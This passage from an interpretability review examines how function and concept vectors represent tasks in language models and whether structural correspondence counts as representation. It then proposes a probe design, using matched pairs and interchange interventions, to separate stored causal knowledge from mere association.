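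The two methods' top five heads did not overlap in any of the four models tested, which came from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. Function vectors for the same concept were almost orthogonal between open and multiple-choice questions, so a researcher comparing them by cosine similarity might conclude that the model had no common representation of the concept.

The vectors also had different effects. In one test, a prompt mixed examples of opposites with examples of French translation and ended with *salty*. The table shows the largest changes in probability, in percentage points, after the researchers added a vector for opposites to Llama 3.1 70B.

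| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | *sweet* +56 | *sweet* +49 |
| Open questions in French | start of a French word +31 | *sweet* +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | *sweet* +35 |

The function vector carried the format along with the concept. The concept vector favoured *sweet* each time, but it could only strengthen a pattern already in the prompt and had almost no effect without examples.

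A good RSA score therefore doesn't identify the part of the network that performs the task. Opiełka and colleagues also restored heads across formats, but this never selected any of the top concept heads. They suggest that the concept heads might detect a task that other heads carry out, or act as a backup. Their method required each head to distinguish all seven concepts, so it could have missed a head that specialises in causes.

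The "causal" vectors are not evidence of causal knowledge either. Every example went from cause to effect, and a model could continue *storm* → *flood* by association once it had recognised the pattern. The experiment included no associated pairs without a causal link, so it could not show whether the vector distinguished causal pairs from merely associated ones.

### When a structural match counts as representation

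Philosophers have asked what else is needed for a match to count as representation. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) considers accounts on which one structure can represent another if the relations within the first mirror those within the second, as distances on a map mirror distances between towns. For example, the cosines between a model's colour vectors partly mirror the similarities between the colours.

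Mirroring alone can't be enough, because it is too common. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain could by chance match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but the frog doesn't represent asteroids. Williams therefore argues that a match counts only if the system exploits it, which involves two conditions:

- **Causal sensitivity:** the system's later processing must respond to the relations in question. If the shades of neurons happened to mirror something, they still wouldn't represent it, since nothing in the brain responds to differences in shade.
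- **Success relevance:** the match must help explain why the system succeeds at its task.

The second condition is hard to establish for language models because word statistics also reflect the world. A model's vectors for cities might match the map only because they match the statistics of city names, and the model might succeed because of those statistics. Erasing or swapping hidden states can show that the model's output depends on them, but not whether the model succeeds because its vectors match the map or because they match the statistics.

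Williams proposes separately altering how well a model's vectors match the facts and how well they match word co-occurrences. The two can differ, since Australia, for example, probably appears more often with Sydney than with its capital, Canberra. Researchers could shift the vectors to fit the true pairs of countries and capitals more closely, then shift them to fit the co-occurrences more closely, and see which change improves the model's performance more. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) did part of this for locations. Moving hidden states away from a city's true coordinates made two models worse at naming its country. But the researchers didn't test the match with co-occurrences, so we can't tell from this result which match the models use.

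The test also requires a standard of success, which Williams takes from the model's training. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and most texts still named Warsaw, "Warsaw" would remain the right answer for a model trained only to predict text, but it would be wrong for a model also trained to answer truthfully. Oddly, this means two models with identical weights could represent different things if they were trained differently. A doctor who wants to know whether a model's advice is sound can use the truth as the standard, regardless of how the model was trained.

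The proposal also applies to causes. Stained fingers and lung cancer are strongly associated, like Australia and Sydney, but neither causes the other. If a model uses a match between its vectors and the causal facts, changing the vectors to reflect this lack of causation more clearly should improve its answers about interventions. The same change should not help if the model uses only co-occurrence.

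### A probe for causal content

The tests above suggest a design that would separate stored causal knowledge from association, word order and instructions in the prompt. Each prompt would name two things without saying how they are related, as in "Consider smoking and lung cancer." The probe would assign each pair one of three labels: the first causes the second, the second causes the first, or neither causes the other.

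**Matched pairs.** Each causal pair would have a non-causal counterpart, matched on M*, neighbouring words and word frequency. Two effects of a common cause, such as sunburn and ice cream sales, make a good non-causal pair.

Every cause-effect pair would appear in both orders, with the label changed to match. Words should also change roles between pairs. Obesity is an effect of overeating and a cause of diabetes, so a probe could not succeed by learning that obesity is usually a cause or usually an effect. Half the causes should be rarer than their effects, so that word frequency does not predict the label.

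**Held-out domains.** Researchers would train the probe on, say, medicine, ecology and engineering, test it on economics with new words and sentence frames, and then repeat this with each of the other fields held out. Because the test words are new, a random-label control would be of little use. A better comparison is a second probe that receives only word frequencies and vectors built from M*. The hidden states contain something beyond co-occurrence only if the first probe clearly outperforms the second. With 400 test pairs in each field, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points, compared with 11 for the 80 questions Ding and Zhang used.

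Distributed alignment search would use a rotation of the hidden state at a middle layer to find the part that carries the relation. The model should read the pair before the question, and the intervention should swap that part at the pair's tokens. The model hasn't seen the question at that point, so the swapped part can't contain a ready-made answer.

Suppose the base prompt mentions smoking and lung cancer, and the source prompt mentions stained fingers and lung cancer. After the swap, researchers would ask two questions about smoking. Without the swap, the answer to both is "Yes".

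| What the swapped part carries | Would cancer become rarer if nobody smoked? | Is cancer more common among smokers? |
|---|---|---|
| A causal link | No | Yes |
| Strength of association | Yes | Yes |
| A general tendency to say "No" | No | No |

The answers to the two questions should differ only if the link is causal. A second swap, from a pair in which the effect comes first, would test direction. After this swap, the model should answer no when asked whether removing the first thing would reduce the second, and yes when asked whether removing the second would reduce the first. Swapping between two causal pairs with the same direction should leave the answers unchanged.

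If changing part of the hidden states doesn't change the model's answers at all, the model may have recovered the relation from the names of the two things at another layer. Researchers should therefore start by swapping the entire hidden states of both words. If that also has no effect, they have chosen the wrong layer, and the result is not evidence for or against the model encoding the causal relation.
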